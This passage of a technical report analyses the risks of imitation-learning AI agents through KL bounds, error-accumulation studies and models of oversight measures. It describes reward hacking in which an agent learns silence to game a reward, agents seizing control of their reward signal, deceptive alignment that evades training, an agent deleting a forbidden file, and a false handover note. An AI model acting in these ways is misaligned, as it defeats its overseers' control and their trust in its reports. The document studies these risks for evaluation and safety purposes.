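where K is the length in bits of the shortest description. U is the reward function, E is the event, and vξ is the reward the agent aims for multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for finding a policy that reaches that reward. None of these terms grows with the number of steps left after the event. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would cost at most 69 nats, and an average allowance of 0.001 nats per token would cover it after about 69,000 tokens.

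More demonstrations help very little. They can only include more of the simplest events, so that the next new event takes slightly longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

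The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible, because an agent could get maximum reward permanently by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. The theorem shows that a policy with near-optimal reward exists within the limit, but not that training would find one. It is also about an ideal predictor, and a neural network may not favour simple programs in the same way.

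A limit on total variation would be worse, even if it measured distance from the engineer herself. Moving 1 percent of probability adds 0.01 to the total variation, whether the agent moves it to a common action or to one she would never take. The agent therefore makes only reward-maximising actions more likely, as Cohen and colleagues prove. Under a limit of 0.01, the agent could delete the database with a probability of 1 percent, whereas any finite KL limit measured from the engineer would rule out the deletion completely.

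### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played the teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A smaller model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent's reward was the total score. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The researchers gave the agent a total KL allowance of either 10 or 20 nats per episode, which it could divide across the episode in any way.

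With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in return, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silences, after which the unmodified model itself predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy but sustained it less reliably.

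GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 10-nat agent | Unmodified model, 84.7% |
| Unmodified model against 20-nat agent | Unmodified model, 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% |

In another test, Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total KL allowance the same, which halved the average KL per token. The agent gave empty replies about as often as before when the allowance was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20. The lower KL per token did not bring the agent closer to normal behaviour, and they recommend that developers track total KL instead.

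They also argue that the agent moved further from real conversations than from the model. An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of every 22,000 real conversations, though they didn't measure this.

The experiment is small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. It supports the claim that a small KL divergence is enough for an agent to switch a language model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. The pattern here was silence in a chat, which is far less harmful than a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are generally simple.

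### Measuring divergence from the cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL limit from the cautious imitator of 2022 instead of an ordinary one. As long as it keeps the true hypothesis, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator, so a limit on the former also applies to the latter. In the migration example, an agent that is certain to delete the table has a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from an ordinary Bayesian imitator, but an infinite KL from the cautious one.

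With the repair, even ordinary behaviour uses up the agent's allowance. If the agent chose exactly as the engineer does, running the migration 70 percent of the time, it would use 0.24 nats per migration while hypothesis 2 remained. An allowance of 10 nats would run out after about 42 migrations. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and ask for help. They also accept that the limit may keep the agent from using good strategies that no person would think of.

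Nobody has a practical way to build the cautious imitator for a large model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them gives might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. Models trained on the same logs could all be wrong in the same way about a situation the engineer never faced, and then the imitator would not ask for help.

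Readers of Cohen, Hutter and colleagues' forum post about the paper raised other doubts. One argued that if an agent can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, an imitator can probably work out what normal behaviour would be. Another replied that reward generalises further, because curing malaria is a good result even if it takes steps that no demonstrator would have taken. A limit based on the demonstrator's behaviour could therefore rule out useful work as well as harm.

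A third suggestion was to apply the KL penalty at several scales, such as to each token and to a summary of the conversation. A teacher who never speaks might look far stranger in a summary than in any single token. The commenter noted that someone would need to test whether the model gives such summaries a low probability.

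## How errors accumulate in current language-model agents

The theorems bound how fast an imitator's errors can add up, but evaluators also want to know how fast they add up in the agents developers use now. Most available measurements count mistakes at a task, such as a wrong sum or a bad tool call, rather than departures from a demonstrator's behavior.

LeCun made the best-known prediction, that if each token has a probability $e$ of going wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.001$, that probability is 0.74 for 300 tokens and about 0.00005 for 10,000. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) trace the argument to a 2023 LeCun slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They point out that such a formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never corrects a mistake.

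The first assumption is stronger than necessary. The *hazard* is the probability of a first error at the next step, given no errors so far. The chance of n steps without an error is the product of one minus the hazard at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. So the formula gives the chance of a flawless run whenever the hazard is constant. It does not describe what happens after a first error. The error may make further errors more likely, it may simply remain, or the agent may repair it.

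Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's. A model with a constant error rate e has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-e)$ steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and 693 at 0.1 percent. Raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore makes the achievable task about ten times longer, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

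### A running sum

To test whether the error rate is constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the two smallest of the seven models the researchers tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, the drop would have taken 69 turns. The researchers also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. This accuracy fell over successive turns, so the models' error rate wasn't constant.

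A model's accuracy could fall because the text it reads gets longer, or because that text contains its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

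Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they became less accurate as the share of inserted errors rose. By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

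Other remedies worked less well. Telling the models to check their previous total first helped some of them early on, but the checks used up the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the models only their most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

A separate test measured how many words each model could receive at once and still give the correct total at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's chance of error was the same at every step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps.

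Keeping a running sum is very different from software engineering, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs that other researchers had annotated on three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is hard, so this is weaker evidence than the rewritten histories.

### One mistake that stays

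*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested one of the same models, Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, over 400 steps. Each message contained a record, and the model had to say how many records it had received so far, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. Serval scored each part of the answer separately.

The hazard for copying and adding stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent per step throughout, while the hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent before step 200 to 1.1 percent afterwards. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. So a single agent's hazard can stay roughly constant for one part of its work and rise for another.

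The rise occurred because the questions became harder. Codes that came back after 150 or 300 steps could only appear late in the run, and by then the model also had more old codes to confuse with new ones. The model didn't get worse at questions of the same difficulty. Among codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.

At about step 100, Serval then replaced the count in the model's previous answer with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. It added 1 correctly at each later step, so it made no further mistakes under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, but every later count was wrong. A single error can therefore make the rest of a run wrong without increasing the rate of new errors. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned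 to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Putting a block of irrelevant text before each message also made the counter fail in every run, as did a list of the codes seen so far, which Serval had meant to help. Step number alone is therefore a poor predictor of an agent's error rate, because what the surrounding software adds to the context can have a larger effect.

These experiments used models from 2025. The nearest evidence for the leading models of 2026 is *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models write code that simulates 3D worlds. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's scores fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level when the simulation had 13 stages. Its scores fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex software. The benchmark shows that long tasks are still harder for these models, but it doesn't test self-conditioning. A constant hazard would also make scores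 fall as stages are added.

### Constant hazard and METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the *50% time horizon* is the length at which that curve falls to 50 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. The chance of success would then halve each time a task grew by one 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success.

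If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon should be ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes on its original set of tasks, a ratio of nearly 11. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give the agent a 94% chance of completing a 27-minute task, compared with 80% on METR's curve.

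Differences between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall as a task goes on, even if each task's hazard is constant. Suppose that at every length 30 percent of tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other 70 percent are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Among tasks that last a few minutes, the agent fails some of both kinds. Among tasks that last several hours, it fails nearly all the hard ones early on, so extra length adds only a few failures on easy ones. The average hazard therefore falls from 1.1 percent per minute at the start to 0.14 percent per minute after two hours.

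| | One constant hazard | Two kinds of task | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 51 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% horizon | 93 min | 26 min | 27 min |
| 99% horizon | 4 min | 54 seconds | 7 seconds |

The last two columns match the published horizons about equally well but differ eightfold at 99 percent reliability. The two published horizons therefore give very little information about how long an agent can work at the reliability an evaluator would want for a long unattended run.

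Ord had mentioned the effect of mixed difficulty in a footnote. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in early 2026 and concluded that hazards decline. Zhao proves that the curves can't support that conclusion either. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards within tasks.

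Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that an agent succeeds on a 30-minute task twice equals its chance of succeeding once on a 60-minute task, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the hazard rises during a task, success on the 60-minute task is less likely than two successes on the 30-minute task. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In METR's first data release, all five of the leading models showed a rising hazard.

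The results from the second release are less clear. For pairs of runs that started at different times, three of five leading models showed a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times, none of ten models did. The method assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer task, which can't be tested with METR's data. An apparent rise in hazard within tasks might only mean that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times would lead us to expect.

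There is independent evidence that difficulty for models does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also found, as Zhao reports, that repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty.

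According to Ord, METR's researchers warned that their tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents and have lax limits on resources. In May 2026 METR also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For now, its horizons are useful for comparing models, but they don't establish how the hazard changes during a task.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

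LeCun's second assumption, that errors are never repaired, is too pessimistic for agents that use tools. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. Wrong steps made up 4 to 14 percent of the steps in successful runs, depending on the benchmark, and 32 to 65 percent in failed runs.

Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it is also labeled wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Because the labels combine new errors with the consequences of old ones, the large gap does not show that mistakes cause new mistakes.

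Fan and colleagues also found that the timing of the first error varied by benchmark. On two sets of research questions, many first errors occurred at the first step, often because of a badly formatted tool call. On τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, they tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misread a new request. Per-step error rates can also be misleading. The smallest model had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make errors.

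In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mark each clear error and judge whether the agent later recovered from it.

| | BFCL-v3 (multi-turn tool calls) | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps that were errors | 16% | 29% |
| Erroneous steps later repaired | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which all were repaired | 18% | 3% |

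This small model repaired fewer than one error in five, and a larger one may do better. The judging is also uncertain. When Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges against the human labels, the best correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Terra was not among them and may be more accurate, but an error rate that depends on a model judge still needs a human check.

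Persistent errors also seem to matter more than any gradual loss of skill. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted models' failures in long data-analysis sessions and attributed between 52 percent (for GPT-5.4) and 69 percent (for Kimi-K2.6) of them to the length of the session rather than to ordinary coding or reasoning mistakes. In the largest group, the model handled the current turn correctly but relied on a wrong intermediate result from earlier.

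*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a constant hazard in agents with tools. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot by adding subtasks. If the hazard per subtask were constant, the first additions should reduce success the most. At 90 percent success per subtask, for example, the second subtask lowers overall success by 9 points and the sixth by only about 6. Instead, success mostly held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later for databases and operating systems. However, an added subtask can require several actions and more coordination, so subtasks aren't equal steps, and part of the drop may reflect harder work rather than accumulated mistakes.

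These studies don't support a single accumulation pattern for all agents. In models that answer without reasoning, earlier mistakes clearly made later ones more likely, at least on a running sum. In agents that use tools, the evidence better supports a pattern in which an early mistake usually goes uncorrected and spoils later work, though it is occasionally repaired. No study shows that the hazard is constant within individual tasks, so a constant hazard is best treated as a baseline for comparison.

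### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that developers can also change how errors accumulate by changing the system around the model. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

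The system splits the task into single moves. For each move, it queries a language model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, then makes that move. The next query starts from the resulting position and leaves out the losing answers, so the model can't condition on any mistakes in them.

A little arithmetic shows why a modest lead is enough. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and treat all wrong answers as one candidate. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, a wrong move wins with probability

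$$\frac{1}{1+\big((1-q)/q\big)^k}.$$

With q = 0.002 and k = 3, the chance that the vote picks a wrong move is about 8 in a billion. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of at least one wrong move is about 0.8 percent. Using a single answer per move instead would give about 2,100 errors. LeCun's formula still applies to this system, but e is now the error rate of the vote, which falls exponentially as the required lead grows.

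Independence between errors is the hardest condition for voting to meet. If a position misleads the model into answering wrongly most of the time, more votes make the wrong move more likely to win. In the actual run, a few moves needed noticeably more votes than the rest, which the paper treats as a possible concern. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on their running sum. They kept the long history in place when voting, and errors caused by a shared history are probably less independent.

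The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the next move depends only on the current position and a known strategy, and identical answers are easy to recognise. In software work, by contrast, an engineer's next command may depend on something she read two hours ago, and two good patches rarely match word for word. Voting is easier to apply to the few yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run a command that deletes data.

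### What to record from one's own agent

Published rates vary so much between tasks and models that an evaluator needs rates from the agent in question, on work like its own. Three are worth recording:

| Rate | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| First error at call t | Runs whose first error is at call t | Runs that reach call t without an error |
| New errors after an error | Later calls with a fresh mistake | All later calls in runs that already contain an error |
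| Repair within 20 calls | Errors the agent undoes within 20 calls | Errors with at least 20 calls remaining |

For the second rate, a call that is sensible given an earlier mistake should not count as a new mistake. Otherwise a single wrong edit would look like a sudden loss of ability. Runs that end early count up to the call at which they stop. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a suitable method, a logistic regression that estimates a separate baseline rate for each step instead of assuming a constant one. The paper applies it to an agent's decision to claim, which ends the episode, but the same calculation works for a first error.

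All three rates may depend on how much text is in the context. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to and the information a system keeps between sessions can vary independently. In ordinary runs, the step number and context length rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. To separate them, an evaluator can have the agent do the same task with a short history, with a summary of a long one and with the full long history. The evaluator also needs to run each task several times, because otherwise a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard.

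Serval's counter made no errors in 8,000 steps, but those steps came from only 20 runs, and errors within a run are not independent. If each run counts as one observation, the data are compatible with failures in up to 17 percent of runs.

These rates all describe task errors and, like an average divergence, can't be converted into rates of dangerous acts. None of these studies measures how often a specific dangerous act first occurs per call in ordinary work, or whether it becomes more likely after a mistake. An evaluator would have to measure both in a sandbox and include blocked attempts in the count.

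Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was told at the start not to modify sensitive system files. It later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. An evaluator can test whether such lapses become more frequent as trajectories get longer by giving a prohibition at call 1 and creating an opportunity to break it at calls 10, 100 and 1,000. Some actions can't be undone, and Fan and colleagues give the examples of an email sent in error and a deleted file. For dangerous actions, it is therefore useful to record how much damage was done before anyone noticed.

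## Estimating the chance of disaster in a run of a million steps

Suppose an operator will let the coding agent run for a million steps only if the chance that it ever deletes the production database is below one in a thousand. The engineer it imitates would never delete the database. The evaluator has an estimate of κ, the average KL per step, and has to decide whether κ is small enough to meet that limit.

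### From accumulated KL to the probability of an event

Call the deletion E. Every trajectory the engineer can produce avoids E, so the imitator's chance of avoiding it is at least the total probability it gives to her trajectories. By the chain rule, the forward KL for the whole run is Tκ, and therefore

$$1-Q(E)\;\ge\sum_{\tau:\,P(\tau)>0}Q(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\right]\ge\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\right]\right)=e^{-T\kappa}.$$

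The second inequality is Jensen's: the average of a positive quantity is never less than the exponential of its average logarithm. Rearranging gives

$$Q(E)\le 1-e^{-T\kappa}.$$

The bound $1-e^{-T\kappa}$ is also the probability that an event with a constant hazard of κ happens within T steps, so κ is an upper limit on the average hazard. An imitator reaches this limit exactly if it copies the engineer except for a small, fixed chance, $1-e^{-\kappa}$, of deleting the database at each step. Its forward KL per step is κ, and the database survives T steps with probability $e^{-T\kappa}$, so an evaluator who knows only κ and T can't improve on the bound.

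To keep the chance of deletion below one in a thousand over a million steps, the total must stay below 0.001 nats, so κ must be below a billionth of a nat. If a step is a tool call of 40 tokens, the limit per token is 40 times smaller.

Ordinary methods can't measure a divergence that small. Software usually stores a model's probabilities with about seven significant digits or fewer, so the rounding error at one step can be a hundred times larger than this κ. Counting deletions in a sandbox is no easier, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the hazard is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion steps without a deletion, or 3,000 complete runs.

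### What a measured divergence allows

In their software study, Li and colleagues measured about 0.10 nats per token for the students that stayed closest to their teacher. (The paper gives no unit, but natural logarithms are standard.) If that rate stayed constant, the total would reach 1 nat after ten tokens and 100,000 nats after a million. The bound would be $1-e^{-100{,}000}$, a decimal that begins with more than 43,000 nines. The measured rate is a hundred million times larger than the operator's target allows, and all the training in the study reduced it by less than a factor of three, from about 0.27.

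The formula doesn't strictly apply to this measurement, because Li and colleagues measured reverse KL on histories the student reached. To use the reverse direction, let p be the demonstrator's probability of the event and q the imitator's. Merging all trajectories into two groups, those with the event and those without, can't increase the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\ge\;q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

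The forward bound for an event the demonstrator sometimes causes is the same expression with p and q swapped. The table gives the largest q consistent with the bound in each direction when the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the event over the whole run.

| Total KL over the run (nats) | Forward bound | Reverse bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
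| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The reverse bound is tighter, but it depends on p, which the evaluator rarely knows. It stops limiting the imitator's chance of disaster once the total exceeds ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats in this example and takes 138 tokens to reach at 0.10 nats per token. For a total of 100,000 nats to be informative, p would have to be below $e^{-100{,}000}$. If the teacher is a language model, p is positive because the model gives every token some probability, but nobody can estimate a number that small by observing the teacher. If the teacher is a human who never causes the event, the reverse total is infinite unless the imitator's chance is exactly zero, so it gives no usable limit.

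An empty bound doesn't show whether the agent is dangerous or safe. The risk can be zero even when the limit is 100 percent. The imitator that preferred "start" to "begin", for example, had a forward total of 20,400 nats over a million steps and no risk. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of deletion can add as little as 0.001 nats to the forward total. If the agent's total were 100,000 nats, that risk would account for one part in a hundred million of it, and no measurement of the total could reveal it.

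The evaluator could try to remove the harmless differences by treating every action other than deletion as the same action. If the demonstrator never deletes the database, the remaining forward divergence at a step is −ln(1 − h), where h is the imitator's hazard, its chance of deleting the database at that step given that it hasn't already done so. When h is small, this is approximately h. To calculate the divergence, the evaluator would therefore already need to know the hazard on the histories that the imitator itself reaches. A better estimate has to describe how the agent gets from ordinary work to a disaster.

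### A model with three states

Suppose that at each step the agent is on track, off track or in a disaster. It is on track while it does things the engineer might do. At each step on track, it goes off track with probability a. At each step off track, it returns with probability r or causes the disaster with probability b. The disaster is permanent, and for now, assume the agent can cause it only while off track.

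Suppose a and b are each one in a million. If the agent never returns, a disaster requires two one-in-a-million events, one after the other. A million steps contain one such event on average, and the chance of at least two is 1 − 2/e, or about 26 percent.

Now suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance of returning to the track at each step it is off. It still leaves the track about once in the run but stays off for only about 100 steps. Each departure ends in disaster with probability b/(b + r), about one in 10,000, so the risk for the whole run is about 0.01 percent.

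| Steps | Never returns | Returns with chance 1 in 100,000 per step | Returns with chance 1 in 100 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | 7.4% | 0.01% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.95% | 56% | 0.1% |

In the second column, the risk grows roughly with the square of the horizon T, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 steps multiplies it by 94. There are about T²/2 ways to choose one step for the departure and a later one for the disaster, so the risk is about abT²/2 as long as aT and bT are small. Ross and Bagnell found the same growth for cost, but here it applies to the probability of a single event. This is consistent with the linear bound on single events, because the chance of a departure still grows only in proportion to T. With recovery, a departure can lead to disaster only within about the next 1/r steps. The risk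 then grows as abT/r once the run is much longer than 1/r, which is why the last column rises only tenfold per row.

All three agents have the same forward KL. The engineer never leaves the track, so each agent's departures take a millionth of the probability away from her actions at each step, and κ is a millionth of a nat. Over a million steps the KL bound is 63 percent for all three, although their actual risks differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Two agents with the same κ can therefore need very different supervision, depending on how they behave after a mistake.

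The estimate is sensitive to departures that the agent never repairs. If 99 percent of departures have the 1 percent chance of return per step and the other 1 percent are permanent, the risk over a million steps is about 0.38 percent instead of 0.01 percent. An evaluator who measured only the typical recovery time would miss nearly all of this risk. In the small model that repaired fewer than one task error in five, most errors were permanent or nearly so. If the coding agent repaired one departure in five immediately and never repaired the rest, the risk would fall only from 26 percent to about 22 percent.

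The agent may also go straight from ordinary work to the disaster, with probability d at each step, which adds about dT to the risk over T steps. If d is one in a billion, this direct route adds 0.1 percent over a million steps, ten times as much as the indirect route adds for the agent that recovers well. Improving that agent's recovery further would barely change its total risk.

Splitting the risk into stages also lets the evaluator measure part of it with far fewer steps. The evaluator can start sandbox sessions in off-track states, for example with a wrong configuration file already in place, instead of waiting for the agent to make the mistake. About 3 million off-track steps without a disaster would support a value of b below one in a million. Testing complete runs to show that the overall risk is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 runs, or 30 billion steps. The accuracy of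 the staged estimate depends on which off-track states the evaluator chooses, and steps from the same session aren't independent evidence. This method also doesn't help estimate d, because the direct route has no intermediate state to start from.

### Resets, checkpoints and vetoes

A reset ends the session after L steps and returns both the agent and its environment to a known good state. Risk then grows with the square of the number of steps only within each session. Each session has a risk of about abL²/2 and there are T/L sessions, so the total risk is about abLT/2. Over a million steps, resetting every 1,000 steps lowers the risk from 26 percent to 0.05 percent. The resets don't change the KL bound, because the total KL is still Tκ.

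The reset has to include the environment. If the operator clears the agent's context but leaves a wrong edit in the repository, the next session starts with that error in place. A handover note can also pass on an error. If the agent writes that it has checked the backups when it hasn't, its successor will build on the mistake.

A checkpoint saves a good state that someone can return to after finding a problem, so its effect depends on detection. Suppose the system is inspected every 1,000 steps, and each inspection has a 50 percent chance of catching a departure in progress and rolling the system back. On average, a departure lasts 500 steps before the first inspection and another 1,000 because of missed inspections, so the agent stays off track for 1,500 steps and the risk is about 0.15 percent. A checkpoint can also make the disaster reversible. If a copy of the database is out of the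 agent's reach, losing the original becomes an outage of a few hours, but restoring a saved state can't undo a sent email or a leaked password.

A veto requires a person or another system to approve every irreversible action. If the reviewer misses a share m of the dangerous ones, b and d are both multiplied by m. Of these measures, only the veto reduces the risk from the direct route. The table assumes that a and b are one in a million, d is one in a billion, the agent never returns to the track unaided, and the veto stops 99 percent of dangerous actions.

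| Measure | Risk after a departure | Direct risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 0.1% |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Checkpoint every 1,000 steps, catching half | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Veto on irreversible actions | 0.37% | 0.001% |
| Reset and veto | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

The last row meets the operator's target by a wide margin, but only if the measures work as the formula assumes. If a tenth of the ways to delete the database don't trigger a review, the veto cuts the risk per step to about 11 percent of its former value instead of 1 percent. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal gives the reviewer many chances to make a mistake. A reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day may also stop reading them carefully, which would raise m without anyone noticing.

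Stopping earlier also lowers the risk. Under the same assumptions, a run of 100,000 steps has a risk of 0.47 percent. Ten such runs with fresh starts have a combined risk of about 4.6 percent, compared with 26 percent for one continuous run, so even occasional resets reduce the risk.

### A thousand runs of the same model

A developer who sells the agent to a thousand customers has to consider the risk across all their runs. If each run has a 0.01 percent chance of disaster and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10 percent. For the agent that never returns to the track, the expected number of disasters is 264.

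Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. They have the same weights, so a gap in the training data affects all of them. They may read the same wrong documentation or receive the same faulty software update at the same time. If a date triggers the failure, as in the theorem about reward-seeking agents and events that have never happened before, every copy encounters the trigger at once.

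Dependence between runs can't push the chance of at least one disaster above 10 percent, because that chance is at most the sum of the risks of the individual runs. If the runs share a hidden flaw, disasters are less likely to occur at all, but more likely to occur in several runs when they do. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is flawed, that a flawed model has a 1 percent risk in each run, and that a sound model has none. The average risk per run is still 0.01 percent, but disasters happen only if the model is flawed.

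| How the 1,000 runs are related | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| Hidden flaw in the model | 1% | 10 |
| All fail or none does | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The expected number of disasters is 0.1 in every row. The last row may still be much worse than the others if customers can survive one outage but not a thousand at once, or if the copies are supposed to back each other up. Linked failures also make a second copy of the model a poor reviewer, because the misunderstanding that led the first copy to propose a dangerous command may lead the second to approve it. Past success is weaker evidence when failures are linked. A thousand clean runs in June count as a thousand observations if the runs are independent, but they may count as only one if the danger is a condition that first arises in July.

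Copies can also influence one another. If one copy writes a wrong instruction into a shared document and others read it, a single mistake can spread to many runs.

### Would a good imitator cause a catastrophe?

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator of people very likely would not take control of humanity, a question the calculations leave open. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas training pushes it to become indistinguishable from one. For this reason, they expect anyone who claims the opposite to argue rigorously, and they rebut six arguments for that claim.

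For an evaluator, the most worrying of the six is the one about *deceptive alignment*, because it predicts a κ close to zero throughout testing. Hubinger and colleagues developed it for a different kind of training. In the version that Cohen and Hutter reconstruct for imitators, part of the network has its own goal. That part copies people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and it pursues its goal after deployment.

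Cohen and Hutter give two main replies. First, training rewards only accurate predictions, so nothing requires a scheming part of the network to model a world that continues after the next weight update. Second, during training the scheming part would be useful only for approving whatever the imitating part produces. A fixed "yes" does that just as well, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with something simpler or more useful. They don't consider the second reply conclusive, since it depends on the network's design and becomes more complicated if the two parts share weights.

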